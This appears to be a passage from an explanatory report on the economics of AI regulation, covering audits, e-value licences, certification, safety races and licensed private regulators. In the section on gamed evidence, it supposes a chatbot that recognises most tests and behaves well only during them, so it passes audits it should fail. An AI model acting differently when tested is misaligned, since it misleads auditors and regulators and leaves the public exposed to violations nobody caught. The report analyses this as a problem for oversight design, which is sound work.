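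| White House Accord | Company | Not defined | An auditor whom the company picks, and its board | The company's own minimum standards | No penalty under the Accord |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation seeking a certificate | Policies, records and interviews | A certifier | Conformity with the standard | Loss of the certificate |

In every row, the company being assessed either sets part of the threshold or has considerable freedom to interpret it. None of the five has a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule's 0.8.

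### Proof of procedure and proof of outcome

A developer might use a filter to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It could show that it has a policy on filters or that the filter runs as the policy describes, which are both proof of procedure. It could also show that the filter stops dangerous requests, which is proof of outcome.

Cooley sees Illinois as part of a move from documenting how a company manages risk towards showing that its processes work as intended. This is an advance, because an auditor who checked whether a filter was running could have found a lapse like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats. But that check would not prove that the filter works. A developer could run a poor filter on every conversation, as its framework promised, and the auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance.

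Some rules do concern outcomes. Under the AI Act, people must be able to tell they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious, so a chatbot that claims to be human is a problem however careful its developer was. A national authority can also act against a compliant high-risk system if it still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Outside the AI Act, EU equality law lets a rejected applicant challenge a hiring decision. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Cooley reports that Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment, which provides more direct evidence than an audit of procedures.

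The case for proof of procedure is strongest for rare disasters. Suppose a legislature wanted evidence that a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe was below 1% a year. By the rule of three, the evidence would have to cover 300 company-years without a catastrophe. The six signatories of the Accord would together need 50 years to accumulate that record, even if they all posed the same risk and never changed their systems. By contrast, an auditor can check procedures before a release, and legislators can require them before experts agree on how to measure the outcome.

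Requiring proof of outcome, however, would expose the poor filter. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better methods, whereas a mandatory procedure can force a small vendor to produce documents that make no difference to applicants. But under an outcome rule, developers may aim only to meet the measure, as in the example of the shortlist padded at random.

Hiring tools are a good candidate for proof of outcome because hiring decisions are frequent and easy to count, but the EU relies mainly on the vendor's procedures and the vendor's choice of metrics. A law could instead require employers, who know who applies to them, to measure outcomes, while the vendor remained responsible for the tool's design. This would address one defence of the EU's approach, which is that outcomes depend on who applies and the vendor doesn't control that.

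For catastrophic risks, regulators could require proof of smaller outcomes that are common enough to measure. Testers could send disguised dangerous requests through the live system every week and count how many the filter stopped. The results would show whether the filter was on and how well it handled those requests, but not how it would handle an attack the testers hadn't thought of. Such tests could fit the Illinois Act, which requires each framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards are effective. But the Act doesn't specify how often third parties should test or how many requests a filter may miss.

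## How the standard of proof changes who seeks approval

In the earlier example of a regulator that tests 1,000 hiring tools, a tool that passed was much more likely to be fair when 100 of the tools discriminated than when 900 did. That calculation treated the mix of tools as fixed, but developers decide whether to apply, and a lenient test attracts some who wouldn't risk a strict one. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The regulator (the principal) has to rely on evidence from a developer (the agent) that knows more about the product and profits from approval.

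### When bluffing pays

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A drug company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial, which an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't.

Suppose approval is worth $100 million to a company, before subtracting the $10 million cost of the trial. A company with an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval, which is worth $5 million. It would lose $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. A company with an effective drug expects $80 million and applies, so every approved drug works.

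Now suppose approval is worth $1 billion. A 5% chance of that is worth $50 million, and bluffing earns $40 million on average. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, then for every 100 effective drugs that enter trials, 2,000 ineffective ones do too. The regulator approves 80 of the effective drugs and 100 of the ineffective ones, so 56% of approved drugs don't work.

The trial has the same error rates in both cases, and only the revenue from approval differs. The problem gets worse if companies can repeat failed trials. An ineffective drug with a 5% chance of passing each trial needs 20 trials on average. Those trials cost $200 million, but approval still brings in $1 billion. If every company kept trying until its drug passed, about 95% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

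### The deterrence condition

Let *a* be the false-pass rate, *C* the cost of applying and *R* the profit from approval. A developer that knows its product is bad expects to gain *a* × *R* and pays *C*, so bluffing doesn't pay as long as

a × R − C ≤ 0, or a ≤ C ÷ R

The limit is 10% when approval is worth $100 million and 1% when it is worth $1 billion, so a 5% standard is strict enough in the smaller market but too lenient in the larger one. If the regulator cut the false-pass rate to 0.5%, a bluffer in the larger market would lose $5 million per trial on average, and repeating the trial would add to the losses.

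Good developers apply only if their chance of passing, multiplied by *R*, is more than *C*. A stricter test usually lowers their chance too, so a regulator that goes far below the limit can drive away the products it wants.

Bates and colleagues applied the condition to simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assumed that the final trials cost $50 million in total and calculated what a company could expect to earn by submitting a placebo.

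| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

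The standard in the last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. As Bates and colleagues acknowledge, the figures leave out several deterrents to bluffing. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and the company may lose its reputation.

### What a penalty adds

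The prize can be very large compared with the cost of an AI audit. Suppose an audit costs $0.5 million, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for their most limited level, and the market is worth $1 billion. The deterrence limit is 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.05%. At the conventional 5%, a developer with a bad system could expect to gain $49.5 million by applying.

A penalty for failing relaxes the limit. If a developer that fails must pay *F*, a bluffer gains *R* with probability *a*, loses *F* with probability 1 − *a*, and pays *C* either way. Bluffing doesn't pay if

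a × R − (1 − a) × F − C ≤ 0, or a ≤ (C + F) ÷ (R + F)

With a penalty of $100 million, the limit in the illustration rises from 0.05% to 100.5 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. The regulator could achieve the same limit by charging about $91 million for the audit, but every applicant would have to pay that. With the penalty, a good developer with an 80% chance of passing would pay only $20 million on average.

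That is still a lot for a small company. If the same good developer expected to earn $20 million from approval, applying would gain it $15.5 million on average if there were no penalty, but lose it $4.5 million with the penalty. A penalty that grows with the developer's revenue, like the maximum fines under the EU's AI Act, would avoid this. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a start-up has only $5 million left after the audit, a $100 million penalty has the same effect as a $5 million one, and the limit is about 0.55%. With a penalty of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, the limit would be only 0.15%.

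The alternative is a stricter test, which may need less extra evidence than one would expect. By the rule of three, if a chatbot must complete 1,000 test conversations without a violation, one that claims to be human in 0.3% of conversations will pass about 5% of the time. Lowering that false-pass rate to 0.05% takes about 2,530 conversations. The longer test also fails more good chatbots. A chatbot with one violation in 10,000 conversations would fail the shorter test about 10% of the time and the longer one about 22% of the time.

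### Which costs count

The deterrence limit depends heavily on what *C* includes. According to Bates and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Aleksey Tetenov found that even a 15% false-pass rate would deter bluffing for an average drug. Their own conclusion was more worrying because they considered unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, include the cost of developing the product, which has a median of about $650 million for cancer drugs, and let developers choose how much data to collect. Their model has a critical threshold, at which a product exactly as good as the existing ones would just break even by applying. Below that threshold, no product worse than the existing ones applies, so there are no false passes to prevent, and a stricter test only keeps out good products. The best standard is therefore never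 below the critical threshold. Using public data on costs and revenues, they found that the common 5% standard is about right for drugs with typical revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn around $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 10% and 20%, which suggests that 5% keeps out some effective drugs with modest sales.

Development costs matter to a company deciding whether to develop a product, but not to one that already has a disappointing product, because that money is already spent. Bates and colleagues point out that there is a "seemingly infinite supply" of abandoned drug candidates. AI developers are often in the same position by the time of an audit. If a company has spent $300 million training a model that turns out to discriminate, it only has to decide whether to spend another $0.5 million on the audit. Only the audit's cost can deter that company, so the 0.05% limit,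 which is based on that cost, is more realistic than one based on the full cost of development.

In Hossain and colleagues' model, a bluffer always collects the smallest sample the rules allow, because more data would make a bad product less likely to pass. A regulator should therefore set a minimum sample size as well as a false-pass rate.

The model also shows that a regulator can't judge a standard from its applicants alone, because it might mistake an easier test for a harsher one. When a test becomes easier, developers start to submit products that are only slightly better than the existing ones. These fail more often than the strong products that developers were already submitting, so the failure rate among good products that are submitted can rise even though more good products are approved.

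### Developers who aren't sure

So far, we have assumed that bluffers know their products are bad. An AI developer often doesn't know whether its model is bad, especially if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) drop this assumption in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* and calculate the largest share of approved products that could be ineffective.

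Their result makes the deterrence condition look much weaker. In the earlier example of a $10 million trial and a $100 million market, no company would apply with a drug it knew to be ineffective. But a company that gives its drug only a 7% chance of working would apply, because its expected revenue is about $10.3 million, slightly more than the trial costs. If every applicant were like that, about 45% of approved drugs would be ineffective, close to the upper limit of 47% from Shi and colleagues.

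A regulator that wants few bad approvals therefore needs a much stricter standard than one that only deters applicants who know their drug is ineffective. In this market, a 10% false-pass rate is enough to deter those applicants. To guarantee that at most 5% of approved drugs are ineffective, the false-pass rate would have to be about 0.55%, according to the version of the bound that holds whatever an effective drug's chance of passing.

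The mix of applicants can also change suddenly. In one example from the paper, a trial costs 10 and approval is worth 25. One applicant in ten has a product with a 70% chance of being effective, and the others have products with a 20% chance. As the regulator relaxes the test, the more promising tenth start to apply when the false-pass rate reaches about 16%, and the rest at about 32%. These figures imply that when the rest apply, the share of approved products that are ineffective jumps from about 16% to about 58%. A regulator that relaxed its standard in small steps might see little harm until it crossed that second threshold.

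Many companies are also averse to risk, which makes them less likely to apply at any given chance of approval. This makes bluffers easier to deter, but it may also keep away cautious companies with good products.

### Licences that grow with the evidence

A regulator has to know *R* to use the deterrence condition, but developers know far more about their markets than regulators do. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the pass/fail decision with a licence that limits the developer's earnings, with a higher limit for stronger evidence. The licence deters bluffing if its average value for a non-compliant product is no more than *C*.

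An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here that hypothesis is that the product doesn't comply. If the licence is worth *C* times the e-value, where *C* is the cost of applying, then a bluffer's licence is worth at most *C* on average, so a bluffer can't expect to profit. Bates and colleagues proved that a licence deters bluffers if and only if it is worth *C* times some e-value.

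The following example shows how an e-value works. Suppose a regulator considers a chatbot non-compliant if it claims to be human in at least 1% of conversations. The e-value starts at 1. Each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.1. (The factors compare how likely each result is for a chatbot with a violation rate of 0.1% and for one with a rate of 1%.) For a chatbot that breaks the rule exactly 1% of the time, the average factor is

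0.99 × (0.999 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so it can't expect the e-value to grow. A worse chatbot can expect it to shrink. If applying costs $0.5 million, the licence develops like this.

| Result of the test | E-value | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 conversations, no violations | 92 | $46 million |
| 1,000 conversations, no violations | 8,500 | $4.3 billion |
| 1,000 conversations, one violation | 840 | $420 million |
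| 1,000 conversations, ten violations | 0.0000008 | 40 cents |

A cap on profits need not cost good developers much. The cap rises with the e-value, which multiplies with each piece of evidence, so a good developer that collects enough data soon has a cap higher than anything it could hope to earn.

Bates and colleagues would let developers propose any licence that meets the condition. In a single trial, a developer that wants the highest expected profit will choose an all-or-nothing licence. If its market is worth $1 billion and the trial costs $10 million, it can ask for the full $1 billion only if it uses a test that a non-compliant product passes at most 1% of the time. If its market is worth $100 million, that limit rises to 10%. Developers with more to gain therefore choose stricter tests, and the regulator doesn't need to know what their markets are worth.

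Licences that make it unprofitable to apply with a bad product are also provably the safest choice for a regulator that doesn't know how many potential applicants have one. The worst outcome under these licences is that nobody applies. If applying with a bad product is profitable and nearly all potential applicants have one, the harm from false passes outweighs the benefit from the few good products.

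Capping a company's profits would be hard in practice, and the FDA doesn't do it. For AI, a cap on the number of users or decisions might be easier to check. A chatbot developer could start with permission to serve 10,000 customers and earn permission for more. This approach resembles the staged release that Kalra and Paddock recommended for driverless cars.

### Evidence that builds up over time

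In a staged release, a developer may be able to run an ordinary 5% test after every batch of data and stop as soon as it passes. This gives it more chances to pass by luck than a single trial would, so its real false-pass rate is above 5%. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) worked out which licences still deter bluffing when developers may stop whenever they like.

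Their answer is an e-process, a running score that is a valid e-value whenever the developer stops. The chatbot score above is an e-process if the conversations are independent. When the developer receives its licence only at the end, a contract deters bluffers if and only if the licence divided by *C* is an e-process.

Permission to sell along the way is harder, because the regulator can't take back what the developer has already earned. Chugg and colleagues propose milestones. For a non-compliant product, the chance that the score ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, and so on. With an entry cost of $0.5 million, a regulator could offer these rewards:

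- the right to earn $1 million when the score first reaches 10, which is worth at most $100,000 to a bluffer
- a further $10 million at 100, which is also worth at most $100,000
- a further $300 million at 1,000, which is worth at most $300,000

The total value to a bluffer is at most $0.5 million, so bluffing isn't profitable, while a developer with a good product can earn up to $311 million. The regulator could allocate more of this budget to early milestones to help small companies that need income soon, or to late ones to keep weakly tested products off the market.

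Developers can benefit without a perfect strategy. In simulations, simple fixed strategies earned patient applicants at least 98% of the best possible return, while impatient applicants fell further short of it.

The method assumes that the product stays the same while the evidence builds up. If the product could change, a developer could earn a high score with a careful version and then release a careless one. Chugg and colleagues mention a related paper by Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, who use similar tests to protect customers from an AI provider that secretly switches to a worse model.

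### Rules that licences can't enforce

An ideal rule would deter every non-compliant developer and keep every compliant one in the market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) call this the perfect market outcome in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They ask which rules can achieve it when the regulator sees only a system's results and bases licences on them.

They proved that the perfect outcome is possible exactly when the set of failing systems has a certain shape. Each system produces evidence with certain probabilities, such as how often it is right for each group. The failing sets of probabilities must form a credal set, which is closed and convex. Convex means that a random mixture of failing systems always fails too. Closed means, roughly, that a system exactly on the borderline fails.

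A common kind of fairness rule does not meet this condition. In an invented example, a tool must be right more than 70% of the time for every group, and a developer has two models.

| | Right for Group A | Right for Group B | Meets the 70% floor for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 90% | No |
| Model 2 | 90% | 60% | No |
| Coin toss between them for each decision | 75% | 75% | Yes |

Licences can't handle this. Suppose that applying costs $10 million. To deter the developers of both Model 1 and Model 2, every licence on offer must be worth at most $10 million on average for each model. The coin-toss mixture produces Model 1's evidence half the time and Model 2's the other half, so the average value of its licence is halfway between theirs and is also at most $10 million. Its developer therefore can't make a profit, even though the mixture meets the floor. A licence generous enough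 to make the mixture profitable could also make at least one of the failing models profitable.

The other half of the proof assumes that the failing systems do form a credal set. Then, for any compliant system, some way of scoring evidence gives it a higher average score than every failing system. The regulator can adjust that scoring so that the compliant system profits and the failing systems only just fail to.

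Checklists cause the same problem. A tool that must meet separate standards for accuracy and privacy fails if it misses either one, but a mixture of an inaccurate tool and one that leaks private data might meet both. So a regulator could have a separate licence that works perfectly for each requirement and still have none that works for the whole list. This matters because laws such as the EU's AI Act are largely lists of requirements.

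Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing systems as failing. In the example, that would include mixtures of a tool that scores 70% and 100% with one that scores 100% and 70%, so a compliant tool would need to average more than 85% across the two groups. A tool that scored 80% for both would fail. Or the regulator can switch to a measure under which mixtures of failing systems always fail, such as a weighted average of the groups' scores. But a tool that scored 100% for one group and 62% for the other would pass an 80% floor on the simple average, which defeats the purpose of protecting each group.

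In their experiments, the cautious approach also deterred some providers that met the requirement. Providers in one simulation had to keep the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions below 60 percentage points. The licence used a safe but overly strict stand-in for this gap. It deterred the providers that failed the requirement, but also a compliant provider with a gap of 50 points. Providers started to take part only when the gap was down to around 45 points.

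In another experiment, image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background. A model that used the background never earned back its fee of 15, while the licence of a better model grew to the maximum of 250. However, the regulator already had a copy of the bad model to compare against, which made its task much easier than catching a new kind of failure would be.

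### Whether a mixture is evasion

Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way to bypass a rule without improving the underlying models. They are right that the models do not improve, since each is still wrong 40% of the time for one group.

But applicants deal with the tool as a whole, not with each model separately. If a coin toss decides which model judges each applicant, everyone has a 75% chance of a correct decision, whichever group they belong to. If the floor is meant to guarantee each person that chance, the mixture complies. It would be odd to reject it but accept a single model that was right just as often for the same people.

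Tossing the coin once for each employer does look like evasion, because half the employers will use a tool that is wrong for 40% of Group A, and an applicant to one of them gets no benefit from the better tool used by the other half. The developer could also have been right 90% of the time for both groups by sending Group A to Model 2 and Group B to Model 1, although discrimination law may not allow it to treat people differently by group.

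If a rule sets a minimum accuracy, a developer who tosses a coin to choose which model makes each decision is best seen as complying, though poorly. If the legislature wants developers to fix the model that neglects a group, it should apply the rule to each model separately and give auditors enough access to see which model made each decision.

The timing of the coin toss also limits what the theorem rules out. The averaging argument holds for a licence that depends on a single decision, but not for one that depends on a long record. Suppose a regulator looks at 10,000 decisions for each group and grants a licence only if the tool was right at least 72.5% of the time for both. Model 1 and Model 2 would almost never pass. A tool that tossed a coin to choose between them for each decision would almost always pass, because its record would mix the two models' decisions. A tool that tossed once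 and kept the same model throughout would rightly fail, because its record would be that of a single model.

This isn't quite a perfect market outcome, since a tool that was right 71% of the time for both groups would comply but still almost always fail. The regulator could reduce that problem by collecting more data. The theorem is a serious obstacle when evidence is scarce or the licence simply adds up scores from separate decisions, but a much smaller one for a hiring tool that makes thousands of decisions a week.

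### When the evidence can be gamed

All of these models assume that the regulator knows how often a bad product passes. If developers can influence the evidence, the real false-pass rate may be far above the official one.

The chatbot described earlier recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, but breaks the rule in 1% of real conversations. If it couldn't recognise tests, it would pass 1,000 of them without a violation only about 0.004% of the time, well within the 0.05% limit that applies when an audit costs $0.5 million and the market is worth $1 billion. Because it does recognise them, it passes about 61% of the time. A developer that knew this could expect to gain about $600 million by applying. The penalty for failing would have to exceed $1.5 billion to deter it.

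A stricter statistical threshold does little about this, since the chatbot would still pass too often. Later checks on real use could help more. If regulators would probably discover the violations within a year and withdraw the chatbot, a bluffer could count on only one year's profit instead of, say, ten. That would cut *R* to a tenth for bluffers without reducing it for good developers.

The models also assume that a developer can't sell its product without approval. Most of the rules in the previous section don't require an outsider's approval. Under those rules, a developer earns most of *R* whether or not it passes, so the false-pass rate has little effect on who enters the market.

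Requiring approval would put the burden of proof on providers, which Singh and colleagues warn may make it more expensive to enter the market and so favour large companies. They also note that companies don't always maximise expected profit. A company that is too optimistic about its model may apply even when approval is unlikely, and a licence based on its expected profit would not stop it.

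## Whether certification and minimum standards raise investment in safety

The licences and penalties in the previous section mainly affect which products developers submit for approval. Developers also decide how safe to make a product, and a certificate or a minimum standard can change how much safety is worth to them. The arguments in this section are theoretical, so their assumptions matter as much as their results.

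### When buyers can't see safety

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons") may end up being offered only bad ones. The same thing can happen with chatbots. Suppose a safe chatbot costs its developer $80 per customer and an unsafe one costs $40. Suppose also that developers can charge whatever customers will pay, which is $100 for a chatbot they know is safe and $50 for one they know is unsafe.

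Suppose customers value a safe chatbot at $100 and an unsafe one at $50, and a safe one costs $80 per customer to supply. If half the chatbots are safe and customers can't tell which, they will pay only the average value, $75. Developers of safe chatbots lose $5 per customer and leave the market. Customers then realise that only unsafe chatbots remain, and the price falls to $50. Nobody sells a safe chatbot, even though customers value one at $20 more than it costs to supply.

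Safe chatbots could stay on the market if they made up at least 60% of it, because the average value of a chatbot would then be at least $80. But any one developer could save $40 per customer by skipping the safety work, and the price would hardly change. The problem is therefore worse when sellers choose how much to invest than in Akerlof's example, where car owners couldn't change the quality of their cars.

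Now suppose developers of safe chatbots can get a certificate for $5 per customer. A certified chatbot sells for $100 and earns $15, while an uncertified unsafe one earns $10, so a developer that could build either would build the safe one. This depends on three conditions:

- Customers must care enough about safety. If they would pay only $80 for a safe chatbot, a certified one would lose $5.
- The certificate must track quality. If every unsafe chatbot also had one, customers would again pay only the average.
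- The certificate must cost unsafe developers more. An unsafe developer would gain $50 per customer from having one, so it must expect to pay more than that to get it.

The last condition comes from the theory of signalling, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. The certifier can charge safe and unsafe developers the same fee. By the deterrence condition from the previous section, a $5 audit deters unsafe developers as long as their chatbots pass it less than 10% of the time.

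In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to AI, where users usually lack the data and expertise to judge a system. Outsiders can detect some hidden qualities, such as bias, but only by observing many cases. A certifier with thousands of records could see a pattern that one rejected applicant can't. Outsiders can't detect other qualities, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system, without inside information.

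Cihon and colleagues rate self-certification as poor at separating good systems from bad ones because companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. By that reasoning, a vendor's own declaration that its hiring tool complies with the EU's AI Act gives an employer little reason to pay more for the tool, unless the threat of fines keeps vendors honest.

Certification works only if customers care about what it certifies, which is a particular problem for ethical requirements because the person who buys a system is often not the person it harms. An employer chooses the hiring tool, but applicants suffer if it discriminates. If the employer has no reason to prefer a fair tool, even a perfectly accurate certificate won't change which one the employer buys. A minimum standard removes the worst tools from sale whether or not buyers object to them.

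### How a weak standard can lower safety

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and a vendor adapts it for a particular use, such as hiring. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum standard that applies only to the vendor can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest example, the developer first raises safety from zero to some level *x*, which costs it *x*². The vendor then raises safety to a final level *y*, which costs it (*y* − *x*)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *y*, and the two companies have agreed to split it equally.

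Without a standard, the vendor always adds 0.25, because beyond that point its extra costs exceed its half of the extra revenue. The developer also does best by investing 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. If the developer invested nothing, final safety would be 0.25 and the developer's profit would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125.

Suppose a regulator requires the vendor's product to reach 0.4. If the developer invests nothing, the vendor has to raise safety from zero to 0.4. It still makes a small profit, so it does the work instead of leaving the market. The developer collects half of the 0.4 in revenue without spending anything, so its profit is 0.2, more than it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

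| Minimum standard | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the vendor | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the vendor | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the vendor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a vendor-only standard lowers safety if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, so nothing changes. Above 0.5, final safety rises, but the developer does only enough to keep the vendor from leaving. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak standard lowers safety whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The range of harmful standards widens as the developer's share grows. In a version where companies also invest in performance, a vendor-only standard leads the developer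 to invest only in performance.

The remedy is to set standards for both companies. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't reach this outcome through an informal promise. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the vendor would prefer to stop at 0.75, which would leave the developer with a profit of only 0.125. The developer would expect this and invest less. A binding standard lets each company rely on the other, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

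The EU's rules on hiring tools look like the case in which regulation backfires. The vendor must address bias but sets its own threshold, while the developer of the underlying model mainly has to supply documentation about bias. The EU's stricter duties for the most capable models concern systemic risks, so they may do little to make developers work on fairness in hiring.

### A supply chain where the standard doesn't backfire

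In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by contrast, Tsoy (2026) concludes that a minimum standard never reduces total investment in safety, whether it applies to the AI provider or to the firms it serves. The analysis assumes that one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. The provider invests in safety, negotiates an access fee with each firm, and then lets the firms do more safety training of their own. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice.

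The main reason is that the firms do more when the provider does less. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 30, so each firm adds 70. If the provider supplied only 10, each firm would add 90. A standard requiring a total of 90 therefore changes nothing, because the firms would reach 100 anyway. The vendor described by Laufer and colleagues adds the same 0.25 however little the developer contributes, so it makes up for a developer that does less only when a standard requires it.

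This difference comes from assumptions about costs and benefits. Laufer and colleagues assume that each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue but costs more the further the vendor has already raised safety. Tsoy assumes that each extra unit costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so firms in that model stop at the same total level of safety wherever they start.

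It also matters when the parties agree on payment. If the provider's work alone exceeds what the firms want, a lower standard might tempt the provider to do less and leave the rest to the firms. In Tsoy's analysis it doesn't, because the parties negotiate fees after the provider has invested, and firms would pay less for a model that needed more work. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the companies agree on their shares before the provider invests.

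Either assumption could be right for a given company. A hospital with a fixed limit on errors would probably keep working until its chatbot met that limit. A start-up with two engineers and a month to launch might do the same amount of safety work whatever model it received. Setting a standard for both companies is the more cautious choice because it avoids the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found and addresses a problem that Tsoy identifies.

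An AI provider may invest too little in safety. Suppose it could spend $1 million on safety training that would save each of ten client firms $200,000. The total benefit is $2 million, but if the provider can recover only 40% of that through fees, it gets back $800,000 and doesn't invest. The firms would be willing to pay for the training together, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has made its decision. A moderate minimum standard for the provider, or a subsidy, could solve this. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would not increase total investment, because the provider would charge higher fees to offset it.

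Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, explicitly exclude catastrophic risks, and assume perfect enforcement. The firms invest in safety because they lose customers or pay fines after accidents, but a disaster could do far more damage than any company could pay for. Even for ordinary errors, a strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

### Races between developers

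Competition can also discourage safety when the first company to finish wins most of the market. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a race in which developers can take precautions or skip them to move faster. A winner that skipped precautions loses its prize if it causes a disaster.

Suppose safe development takes three years, or two if a developer cuts corners, and the prize is $6 billion. Developers that finish together share the prize, and cutting corners carries a 50% risk of disaster. The table shows what a developer can expect to earn per year of development, ignoring smaller costs and revenues.

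| | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | $1 billion | $0 |
| Developer cuts corners | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |

Each developer earns more by cutting corners on safety, whatever its rival does. But if both cut corners, each expects to earn $0.75 billion a year instead of the $1 billion it would earn if both were safe. With this speed advantage, Han and colleagues find this conflict between individual and shared interests when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers that copy their more successful rivals learn to be safe without regulation. Below 33%, developers as a group earn more by taking the risk, so the researchers describe a rule that stops them as over-regulation.

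That last label is questionable because the calculation counts only the developers' earnings. Few people outside the industry would accept a 30% chance of disaster so that two companies could finish a year earlier. If the calculation included harm to the public, requiring safety would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

A shared standard removes the advantage of cutting corners if it binds every serious competitor and inspectors catch violations before the race is over. In the example, suppose a developer caught cutting corners wins nothing. Cutting corners against a safe rival is then worse for a developer than being safe only if inspectors catch more than a third of violators. A standard that exempts one strong rival, such as one in another country, leaves the others in the situation shown in the right-hand column of the table.

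Developers could also commit to safety voluntarily. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, two developers can agree to be safe and accept a penalty for breaking the agreement. Either may refuse without penalty, but most developers willing to commit will then cut corners too, so refusing no longer gives a developer the chance to race against a safe rival. In the example, a developer that refuses therefore expects $0.75 billion a year, while one that joins and keeps its word expects $1 billion.

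The penalty is essential because without it a developer could promise to be safe, cut corners anyway and expect $1.5 billion. In the simulations, some cheaters survived when punishing a violator slowed the punisher just as much. The White House Accord has no penalty of its own, so by this reasoning it does little to stop a company from joining and then cheating. The simulations also involve 100 players that gradually copy successful strategies. A handful of frontier developers might not have time to learn this way, although they could watch each other more easily.

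### Licensed private regulators

Enforcing a standard requires technical skills that governments often lack. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor the developer and impose penalties. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples transactions to check how a bank's AI behaves. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

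Under this arrangement, the government makes political choices, such as how much disparity to allow in hiring, and private regulators compete to find better methods of checking. Unlike an auditor hired by a developer, a private regulator must satisfy the government as well as its customer. Under an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a regulator could keep its licence only by showing that its approach achieved the required outcomes.

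However, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) acknowledge in *Both eyes open* that developers choose which regulator to hire and will probably pay more for one that judges them favourably. The paper examines how the government could pay regulators to be strict. In its main example, good detection tools cost a regulator 1 unit per developer and catch 60% of unsafe developers, while a lax regulator spends nothing and catches nobody. Developers can see which kind of regulator they have, and many behave safely only if it is strict.

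One option is to pay regulators a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe developer they catch. This fails because a good regulator deters its developers from being unsafe, so it earns no bounties and loses 1 unit, while a lax regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and developers go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator 1.2 units and taking the money back if the government finds an unsafe developer that the regulator missed. A good regulator then earns 0.2 units, and a lax one ends up with nothing. In their simulations, this led many regulators to invest when the developers' race created a conflict, though some still became complacent.

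The payment works only if the government can find violations that a regulator missed, so the government still needs considerable expertise. For hiring tools, it could check a regulator by comparing selection rates across thousands of decisions, but catastrophes are too rare to allow a similar check on regulators of catastrophic risks. A lax regulator of these risks might keep its licence and customers for years, which would give regulators a strong reason to compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark don't expect their approach to suit every situation, and catastrophic risk looks like a case where the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods directly.

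Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government agency that is equally good at detecting violations. The agency deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows developers when the researchers think society would benefit from the risk. They therefore favour private regulators when nobody knows how large the risk is. But they find that over-regulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so the case for private regulators over an equally capable agency is weaker for the most dangerous systems.

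### Whether standards protect large companies

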